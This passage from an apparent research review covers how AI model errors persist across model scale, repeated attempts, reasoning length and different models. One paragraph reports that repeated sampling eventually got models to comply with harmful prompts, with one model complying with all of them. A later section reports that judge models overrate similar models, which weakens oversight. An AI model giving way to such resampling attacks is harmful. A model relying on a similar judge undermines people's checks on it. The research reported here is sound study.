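Models generally did worse on items that people consider harder, but larger models were still unreliable on easy ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60% correct even on the easiest items. Science was an exception, with GPT-4 almost perfect on items up to medium difficulty.

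Wrong answers also became more common in some cases, along with right ones. Zhou and colleagues sorted responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning that the model declined to answer or produced irrelevant text. Early models avoided many questions, while GPT-4 almost never did, and wrong answers replaced many of the avoidant responses. Training models to follow instructions seems to have caused much of this change, since the LLaMA and BLOOM models with this training avoided fewer questions and made more errors than versions of the same size without it.

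These experiments compare groups of items with similar difficulty, so they do not show whether each new model fails on the same easy items. They also exclude models that use long reasoning or outside tools, which are now standard.

In other tests, human judgments of difficulty have predicted difficulty for models much less well. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of items in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of language models. It found that most measures of human difficulty, such as school grade or expert rating, had little or no correlation with difficulty for models. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition math problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 with difficulty for models in grade-school math but at −0.08 in competition math. These results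 probably differ from those of Zhou and colleagues partly because addition problems with 1 to 100 digits vary far more in difficulty than questions written for neighboring school grades.

### From one frontier model to the next

Developers of frontier models rarely publish the models' sizes, so outside researchers compare successive versions instead. A new version may differ in size, training data, training method or all three, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of size. They can still show what happens to hard items as models improve.

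Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 items 50 times each on three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The items covered graduate-level knowledge, olympiad math and following detailed instructions. The researchers counted an item as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. When they shuffled the model labels to simulate no real change, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no changed items.

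Going from the oldest model to the newest produced changes in both directions on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Change in average score | Items that improved | Items that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +3.8 points | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Olympiad math | +3.2 points | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Following instructions | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The same was true of the two smaller steps, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and from GPT-5.5 to Sol. This resembles the result for BERT from five years and several model generations earlier. But Xu and Wu chose benchmarks where many items had middling success rates, because items that every model always solves or always fails cannot show a change, so the shares would probably be smaller on a typical benchmark.

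Some of the declines also reflect formatting rather than ability. The average instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small formatting differences.

Over longer periods, the gains clearly outweigh the losses. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that later generations of frontier models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks it tested. The tasks that only newer models could solve tended to be harder. The gains were significantly concentrated among the harder tasks in research-level math, cybersecurity and command-line work, but not on a health benchmark or Humanity's Last Exam. One would expect this general pattern if models solve tasks roughly in order of difficulty.

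Kordi and colleagues offer a direct test of whether an old ranking still applies to newer models. They estimated difficulty with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. In the version they used,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

The items in each benchmark were ranked by difficulty and divided into ten equal groups. Qwen3 models, which had played no part in the ranking, were then tested on them. Their accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest, so the ranking carried over to new models, at least for groups of items.

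This formula has a limitation for studying persistence: it gives a more able model a better chance on every item, so it cannot represent an item on which the better model does worse. Zhong and colleagues and Xu and Wu both found many such items. A ranking of this kind can describe average difficulty well and still be wrong about particular items.

Difficulty rankings based on models' scores may also become outdated. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* followed a small math model as it improved through reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards correct answers. A probe for human-rated difficulty became more accurate during training, while a probe for difficulty estimated from other models' results became less accurate. The human ratings were for contest math and the model-based ratings were for grade-school math, so the type of problem may explain part of the difference.

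### Whether training on hard items removes them

A developer could train the current model on the kind of item it fails instead of waiting for a larger one. Results so far are mixed. Kordi and colleagues report that Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard tests as models trained on hard data. Other studies found that hard data worked best.

Kordi and colleagues tried to settle the question with finer divisions. They fine-tuned each of seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on one of the ten difficulty groups at a time, then tested it on the other nine. Training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. As the gap widened, the gains shrank, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, for example, training on the hardest items made models worse at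 the easy ones. The pattern was similar for small and large models.

The results also varied by benchmark. Training on one difficulty level barely changed scores on a set of school science questions. On grade-school math, it helped the Qwen models but mostly didn't help the Llama models.

The researchers did not report a model's results on the group of items it had trained on, because the training and test items would have been the same. The experiments therefore show that training on the hardest tenth of items often helps with the next-hardest ones, but they leave out the case that matters most here, which is new items just as hard as those in the training set.

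In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on competition math problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained the models on either all five levels or only the three easiest, and tested them on every level.

| Model size | Accuracy after training on levels 1–3 | Accuracy after training on levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.5% | 18.7% |
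| 1.5B | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3B | 46.9% | 47.0% |

Adding hard problems to the training data did not improve scores even on hard problems. On level 5, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.9% after training only on the easier levels and 12.5% after training on all levels. Training on a random sample of all levels, equal in size to the easy set, gave even worse results, so the difference was not due to the easy set being smaller. However, gaps of two or three points are small, and a different random seed might change them.

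The training method may explain why hard problems helped so little. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average, and the model learns almost nothing about how to solve the problem. At a success rate of 0.8%, which was the rate for the harder programming problem at 1.5 billion parameters, a group of eight attempts would include a success only about 6% of the time.

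Under this explanation, a problem becomes useful for training once the model can sometimes solve it. Yadav and colleagues expect the result to reverse in models with 70 billion parameters or more, but they did not test models that large. If they are right, hard training data becomes more useful as models grow, because larger models succeed often enough to learn from problems that gave smaller ones no training signal.

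### Relative and absolute persistence

Relative persistence holds well for groups of items and less well for single ones. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of problems from materials research, includes 177 problems on which six models' scores differed. For 73% of these problems, models that did better on the rest of the benchmark also tended to do better on the problem itself. The median correlation across all 177 was 0.36. On the other problems, stronger models did no better or did worse. With only six models, some of these exceptions must be due to chance, but exceptions also occurred in the repeated tests of BERT and the GPT models, which ruled out chance.

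The exceptions matter to anyone who uses a small model to search for a large model's failures. In the BERT experiment, by a rough calculation, a tenth or more of BERT-large's errors on the sentence task fell on inputs that BERT-mini handled much better. A search limited to inputs that were hard for the small model would miss many of those errors.

The evidence for absolute persistence is much weaker. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) looked at benchmarks on which no model had reached 80% accuracy. 60% of them dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024, and only two, both tests of video understanding, were from before 2023. Models had reached 80% on most older benchmarks within a few years. But a model that reaches 80% can still miss up to a fifth of the items, and average scores don't show whether different models miss the same ones.

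New benchmarks still include problems that current models can't solve. None of the five general-purpose models in *FrontierMat*'s main comparison, which included two GPT-6 models, solved any of 129 problems. Those problems are hard for the models of October 2026, but a single round of testing cannot show whether they will stay hard. Some may have a low but rising success rate, like the harder programming problem, and more attempts at each problem could reveal which ones.

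## Repeated attempts and longer reasoning

A developer can let a model try an input many times or reason for longer before it answers, without changing the model itself. Extra attempts don't change the chance of success on each attempt, but longer reasoning can raise or lower it.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success is

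pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the average over the problems of the model's chance of solving each one at least once in k attempts. This is also the share of problems it should solve at least once. If p, the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt, is 10%, the model has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row and almost no chance of failing 100. If p is 0.1%, the chance of failing every attempt is 99% for ten attempts and 90% for 100.

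A problem with a higher p has a higher pass@k for every k, so repeated attempts never change which problems are hardest. This relative persistence follows from the formula alone. Absolute persistence, where a problem stays unsolved however many attempts the model makes, is much harder to get because it requires p to be exactly zero. With any p above zero, the model will eventually solve the problem.

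"Solved" has a weak meaning here, because someone still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. Finding it is easy for code that comes with tests but much harder for a question whose answer nobody knows.

### Why the average falls slowly

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, every extra attempt multiplies the chance that all attempts fail by 1 − p, so this failure rate falls exponentially. The average failure rate over a benchmark often falls far more slowly, roughly following a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides the rate by the same number. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that both can be true if enough problems have a very small p.

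After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the problems with p far above 1/k and probably not those with p far below it. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many problems lie close to zero. Suppose their density there is C × p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so for large k

average failure ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) × C × p^(b−1) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

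Replacing kp with a new variable moves k outside the integral as the factor k^(−b). The remaining integral is the constant Γ(b), a value of the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When b is smaller, more problems have p near zero and the average falls more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies this kind of concentration near zero.

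For example, suppose p follows a Beta(0.3, 1) distribution, in which the share of problems with p below any value x is x^0.3. Half of the problems then have p below about 10%, a quarter have p below 1%, and 6% have p below 1 in 10,000. C and b are both 0.3, which gives

average failure ≈ 0.90 × k^(−0.3)

The model leaves about 23% of problems unsolved after 100 attempts and 6% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts only halves the failure rate.

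Real data fit this account. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed repeated attempts by small language models to solve 128 competition math problems, and repeated attempts to get commercial models to comply with 159 harmful prompts. Failure fell exponentially on each problem or prompt, while average failure across them mostly followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was the exception. It complied with every harmful prompt within the allowed number of attempts. It had no group of prompts with p near zero, and its average failure fell faster than any power law.

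The researchers suspect that benchmark design partly explains the pattern. Designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, so a power law may result as much from that choice as from the model.

### Very unlikely or impossible

Now suppose that p is exactly zero for 5% of the problems and follows the same Beta distribution for the rest:

average failure ≈ 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90 × k^(−0.3)

The second term shrinks toward zero but the first does not, so the failure rate never drops below 5%. The table compares this mixture with the original distribution and with a Beta(0.267, 1) distribution, which has slightly more very hard problems but no impossible ones.

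| Attempts | Beta(0.3, 1) | 5% impossible, the rest Beta(0.3, 1) | Beta(0.267, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 78% | 79% |
| 10 | 44% | 47% | 48% |
| 100 | 23% | 26% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 6% | 2% |

Up to 100 attempts, the last two columns differ by only about a point, which is less than the noise in a benchmark of a few hundred problems. A researcher who stopped there could not tell whether 5% of the problems were impossible or none were. Even 10,000 failures in a row on a single problem show only, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3 in 10,000, which does not rule out that the problem is solvable.

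Schaeffer and colleagues work around this limit by fitting a distribution to the success counts and using it to forecast failure rates at larger k. On artificial data with a known exponent, their estimate had about a tenth of the error of one made by fitting a curve to the averages. But the distributions they fit include no problems with a success rate of exactly zero, so the forecasts assume that every problem is solvable.

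Models can solve many problems that look impossible if they get a very large number of attempts. Hu and colleagues tested four small language models on two tasks that are very difficult for such models, identifying films from emoji and working out dates. With up to 10,000 samples per item, the models got most items right at least once. Some of these successes may have been lucky guesses. In their main experiments, the researchers removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it", because a model could produce those by chance.

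### Training and sampling together

Training changes p, so a developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between training and attempts. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies this choice in a network simple enough to analyze mathematically. The network learns to predict a number by adjusting only its last layer, using N training examples.

Each input has a correct average answer, but individual answers scatter around it, and hard inputs have more scatter than easy ones. A constant β describes how common the hardest inputs are, and a smaller β means more of them. During training, the network sees one answer per input. At test time, Levi draws k new answers for an input and counts a success if at least one falls close enough to the network's prediction. A language model works the other way round, since it samples k answers of its own and a grader compares them with one fixed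 reference. Levi argues that this difference affects only the constants in the result:

average failure ≈ A × k^(−β) + B × k^(−γ)

The exponent γ rises as the network's prediction error falls. The term with the smaller exponent shrinks more slowly, so it determines the failure rate when k is large. In a poorly trained network, this is the second term, because the network's own errors make many ordinary inputs look hard. With more training, γ rises past β, and the scatter of the hardest inputs then determines how quickly the failure rate falls with repeated attempts. Further training still lowers the failure rate, but it no longer makes the rate fall faster with each attempt.

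Levi therefore recommends training until the exponent levels off and using the rest of the budget for attempts. Ten times as many attempts halve the failure rate when the exponent is 0.3 and cut it by 90% when the exponent is 1.

The exponent rose with training and then leveled off in two tests on real data. One used photographs that many people had labeled and treated their disagreement as the scatter. The other trained a small language model on between 10 and 6,309 worked solutions to grade-school math problems. Neither test used a large model, and Levi notes that a stronger model might simplify the task itself and so move the limit. The theory also cannot show whether impossible inputs exist, because its scatter follows a bell curve, which never reaches zero and so gives every input some chance of success.

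### Six failures as a test of hardness

Developers often call a problem hard after far fewer attempts. When they build training data from a model's own correct answers, they often discard any problem on which a handful of samples all fail. Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Hard or Just Unreached?* on four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,000 grade-school math problems and 1,000 competition problems, and sampled six answers to each problem. Depending on the model, all six answers failed on 5% to 8% of the grade-school problems and 29% to 44% of the competition problems.

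The researchers then tried six deterministic runs on the unsolved problems, using the same amount of compute as the six samples. In a deterministic run the model always picks the most probable next word, so repeating the run gives the same answer. To vary the runs, they left the model unchanged in one and, in the other five, overwrote its activations for the last word of the prompt at a single point in the network. The replacements were crude, such as zeros, random numbers or a shuffled copy of the originals.

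Together, the six runs solved 10.3% to 22.9% of the previously unsolved problems, depending on the pair. The unaltered run alone solved at most 6%. The researchers conclude that some problems seem hard only because sampling fails to solve them.

The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because drawing more ordinary samples also solves some of these problems, as the paper's counts for grade-school math show.

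| Model | Unsolved after six samples | Solved by two more samples | Solved by six deterministic runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 58 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83 | 8 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | 9 | 10 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 54 | 8 | 11 |

Two more samples solved 28 of these 246 problems, while the first three deterministic runs solved 32 using one and a half times as much compute. In the Beta(0.3, 1) example, six more ordinary attempts would solve about 18% of the problems left after the first six, which is within the range the deterministic runs achieved.

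A fairer comparison keeps the total number of runs fixed. When the researchers replaced one sample with one altered run, the models solved an average of 1.7 more problems per 1,000. That average includes four pairs with a multiple-choice test, where the gains were mostly larger. Four of the eight math pairs had no net gain.

As Zhou, Shah and colleagues acknowledge, an altered model is also not the model people use. Some of the newly solved problems may also be faulty. In one of the paper's examples, two workers earn roughly $10 to $12 an hour, and the reference answer for the difference between their wages is $20. Two altered runs gave that answer and counted as correct.

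Despite these objections, a problem that a model fails six times may still have a success probability p of several percent per attempt. However, 75% to 88% of the unsolved problems remained unsolved after eight deterministic runs.

### What longer reasoning adds

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers offer settings that control how much they write. Longer reasoning helps considerably on some tasks. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of agents on 180 spatial tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 35.0% of the tasks at the lowest setting and 50.6% at the highest, where it wrote about 3.4 times as much. These averages do not show whether the model failed some tasks at the highest setting that it had completed at the lowest.

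Longer reasoning can also move the point where a model starts to fail. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. At medium and high effort, the model was almost perfect on chains of up to 1,024 steps, by which point it had begun to fail at low effort. At 2,048 steps and high effort, it got 94% right in the original presentation but 65% in a logically equivalent one.

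Other failures remain when effort rises but disappear in a newer model. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested models on pictures of mazes. GPT-5.4 solved 13 of the 16 hardest mazes at both low and medium effort. GPT-5.5 solved all 16 at medium effort, though a difference of three mazes is small.

More reasoning effort can partly make up for a weaker model. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment in agents, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the default performance of OpenAI's Astra only at its two highest effort settings, where it wrote 14 to 23 times as much. The smaller Claude 5.5 models never reached that level, and several other models barely improved with more reasoning.

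### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of them when it reasoned at length. Its written reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant numbers.

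In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor of grades, and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model a few examples with real grades largely corrected this.

The researchers either asked for a certain amount of reasoning, or sampled five answers to each question without mentioning length and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. The sharpest fall in accuracy came with the second method. On the fruit task with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. But a model may write more because it is already confused, and R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell under both methods, which is better evidence that the extra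 reasoning caused the errors.

Comparing answers across different problems is even less reliable, because models write more on hard problems. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles and found that longer answers were less accurate (a correlation of −0.58), but length mainly reflected how hard the puzzle was.

Longer reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks however long the models reasoned. They also found that longer reasoning did little harm on tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones in earlier research. Increasing model size and lengthening reasoning therefore seem to reduce accuracy on different inputs.

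Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) made two open models reason for set lengths, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On 60 problems from AIME, a high-school math contest, the better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop of about half a problem. The paper also reports that between the last two lengths, 79 answers changed from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. A net loss of 55 answers on 60 problems is inconsistent with a drop of less than one percentage point, so these counts deserve little weight.

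In the paper's tests on a separate set of math problems, accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens of reasoning for the easiest problems but kept rising until about 8,000 for the hardest. If this pattern holds more widely, long reasoning lowers accuracy mainly on problems the model could already solve.

Newer models can also score lower with more effort. In *Reveree* (2026), which tests how well models work out how finished programs function, Claude Opus scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra-high. These scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes in 29 challenges, so the decline could easily be due to chance. Two OpenAI systems did worse at medium effort than at their default, but did best at the highest setting.

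Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for correct answers that models reach and then abandon. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step and made it answer immediately. On 2025 AIME problems, Qwen3's final answer was right 58.3% of the time, but it gave the right answer at some point on 91.7% of the problems.

The higher figure is close to a pass@k score. Qwen3's reasoning ran to more than 370 steps on average, and each cutoff gave it another chance to be right. Only someone who already knew the answer could have stopped it at the best moment. The researchers also tested a rule that needs no answer key, which stops a model once its answer has stayed the same for five steps. On a group of models that reason about images, this rule lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Qwen3 could therefore produce the right answer to many of the problems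 it missed, but neither the model nor a simple stopping rule could identify it.

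## Whether many different models fail on the same inputs

Having a second model check or replace the first helps only to the extent that the two fail on different inputs.

### How often two models fail together

Suppose two models have error rates p₁ and p₂. If their errors are unrelated, both models will be wrong on a share p₁p₂ of the inputs. The error correlation, ρ, measures how far the actual share departs from that:

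share on which both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This formula is the ordinary correlation coefficient rearranged, with each answer scored 1 if wrong and 0 if right. If two models each have a 10% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the share of inputs both get wrong is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The second model therefore fails on 46% of the inputs that the first one gets wrong.

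A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured average correlations among 15 models of 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. Models from the same developer correlated slightly more than models from different developers.

The correlation can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal. In the earlier example, a small model misses 300 of 1,000 inputs and a large model misses 100, all of them among the 300. The overlap is as large as it can be, but the correlation is only 0.51. The correlation between a weak model and a strong one can therefore be moderate even when the weak model misses every input the strong one misses.

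### Image classifiers

Researchers first studied these overlaps in detail in image classifiers. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It uses the share of images on which two classifiers are either both right or both wrong, and compares this with the share expected by chance:

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

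The two models in the example above agree in this sense on 89.2% of inputs and would agree on 82% by chance, so their error consistency is 0.4. Error consistency equals the error correlation whenever the two models have the same error rate.

Geirhos and colleagues showed the same pictures to people and to sixteen standard networks. The pictures were line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three kinds, the networks were more consistent with each other in which pictures they missed than people were. The highest consistency score, 0.793, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network of a different design. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed pictures. In one comparison, a standard network scored 0.068 with people, while people scored 0.331 with each other.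 The pictures that were hard for networks were therefore different from the ones that people found hard.

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, asked what makes two networks err differently. They trained 13 variants of a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, changing one thing at a time, such as the design, the learning rate or the order of the data. Error consistency with the original network was about 0.7 whatever they changed. It was no higher when the only change was to allow small random differences in the hardware's arithmetic. A network with a different design therefore shared about as many errors with the original as a retrained copy did.

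The 13 networks were all correct on the same 48.2% of the 50,000 test images and all wrong on another 14.3%. Their average accuracy was 69%. If every image had been equally hard and the networks' errors unrelated, all 13 would have been correct on less than 1% of the images and all wrong on practically none.

The researchers then compared 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a network trained without labels, a vision transformer, and OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. This time they used a looser standard that allowed one exception per image. At least 10 of the 11 models were right on 46.0% of images, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%. Wrong labels accounted for only a small part of the shared failures.

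When Meding and colleagues removed both groups of images, error consistency on the rest fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. They conclude that the models agreed because so many images were either very easy or very hard for all of them. However, the method itself causes some of this drop. With only two models, removing every image on which they agree would leave only disagreements. The effect is weaker with 11 or 13 models, but it still lowers the score.

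When people without machine-learning experience were shown one image that was easy for the networks and one that was hard, they picked out the easy one 81% of the time. People can therefore recognize much of what makes an image hard for a network, even though they make different mistakes themselves.

The shared difficulty also appears in the networks' activations. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, rotated the activations of many models into a common space and measured how closely the models agreed on each image. Images that produced similar activations across one group of models also did so across very different groups, and the models tended to give these images the same label. Untrained networks did not show this pattern, so it comes from training. Language models showed a similar but weaker pattern.

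### The same input or the same mistake

Two models can fail on the same question and still give different wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures joint failure and error agreement separately. Joint failure is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. Error agreement is the chance that they give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. If two models each fail on 10% of questions and their failures have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 4.6% of questions and at least one is wrong on 15.4%. Joint failure is then about 30%, while error agreement could be anything from 0% to 100%.

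For a developer who uses one model to check another, whether the models give the same wrong answer matters as much as whether they both fail. If their answers differ, the developer can at least tell that one of them is wrong, but a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models chose the same wrong answer in two large sets of multiple-choice results. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% by chance. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Two Helm models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same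 answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

The researchers also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and compared some of the ratings with a person's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human rating correlated at about 0.65. Part of that correlation comes from the person's ratings, because an unusual human rating shifts every model's difference in the same direction.

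Kim and colleagues used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most on their errors. On the Hugging Face data, error agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, sharing a developer added 2.2 points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, error agreement was about 5 points higher on the Hugging Face data and 13.5 points higher on Helm.

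This does not mean that accurate models fail together more often, because they make fewer errors and the measure covers only questions that both models missed. One possible explanation is that the questions accurate models still miss tend to have one especially tempting wrong option. Another is that some questions have a wrong answer key, so accurate models are marked wrong when they agree on the right answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct than others.

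Questions that every model gets wrong can be rare even when the models that err tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. All 15 were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only five. Yet the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

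Results are less certain in studies with fewer shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. In each pairing, both models were wrong on 12 to 15 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of those. Ding calculated that chance would produce 27% to 38%, allowing for each model's preference for certain answer letters. The difference was statistically significant for two of the Claude models but not for the largest.

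When answers are numerical, researchers can also compare the size and direction of errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every well-informed forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

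### Similarity adjusted for accuracy

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected this with a score called CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency, but the observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option. Chance agreement changes accordingly. If a₁ and a₂ are the models' average probabilities of choosing the correct option, and every question has n options, then:

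chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

Suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right, and that both are right on 45% of the questions and both wrong on 25%. Their error consistency is 0.38 whichever wrong options they choose. Their CAPA is 0.49 if they always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, and 0.06 if they never do.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar they were. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that question difficulty explains the trend.

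Like error consistency, CAPA calculates chance agreement as if every question were equally hard. Two models will therefore score above zero even if all they have in common is that they both struggle with hard questions.

Models are less reliable at checking the answers of similar models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had given the same answers.

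### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

The co-failure rate is the share of inputs on which every model in a group is wrong. For groups of three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate it.

Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the inputs, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of all inputs. Every pairwise correlation between their errors is then zero. The table shows three ways this can happen.

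| | No model wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors always come in pairs | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Errors are unrelated | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Errors come singly or all at once | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the first row, at least one model is right on each input, while in the last row all three fail on a quarter of the inputs. Comparing the models only in pairs would not reveal this difference.

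Chen uses the first and last rows to prove the general point, and shows why it matters to developers who combine models. If a combined system always outputs one of its models' answers, for example by taking a majority vote or sending each question to the model that seems best suited to it, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the co-failure rate. For the three models in the table, that limit is 100%, 87.5% or 75%, depending on the row. A system that writes a new answer after reading the others could in principle exceed it.

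### Sixty-seven models on the same problems

Chen measured the co-failure rate directly for up to 67 models from 21 developers. The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to models with a few billion parameters. The tests used competition math problems from MATH-500, math problems from a harder set, programming problems from contests, and science questions from GPQA Diamond.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | 95% interval |
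|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition math | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0–3% |
| Science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% |

The best single model got 83.6% of the 330 competition problems right, so it missed about 54. All 66 other models also failed on 17 of those, but at least one of them solved each of the remaining 37 or so.

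To judge whether 5.2% is surprisingly high, Chen compared it with a prediction from pairwise correlations. The prediction uses a standard statistical model that *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also applies to language models. It gives each model a hidden score on each input:

score = √ρ × (a random number shared by all models) + √(1 − ρ) × (the model's own random number)

A model is wrong when its hidden score falls below a threshold that depends on its error rate. The correlation between two models' hidden scores, ρ, is higher than the correlation in whether they answer correctly. In Chen's math data, the two correlations averaged 0.78 and 0.53. Using the second as ρ would have made the observed co-failure rate look 32 times as high as predicted. With ρ fitted separately to every pair of models, the predicted rate was 2.3%, less than half the observed 5.2%.

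Chen's explanation is that some inputs make every model fail at once. Suppose this happens on a share π of inputs, and each model fails independently with probability q on the rest. For m models,

co-failure rate = π + (1 − π)q^m

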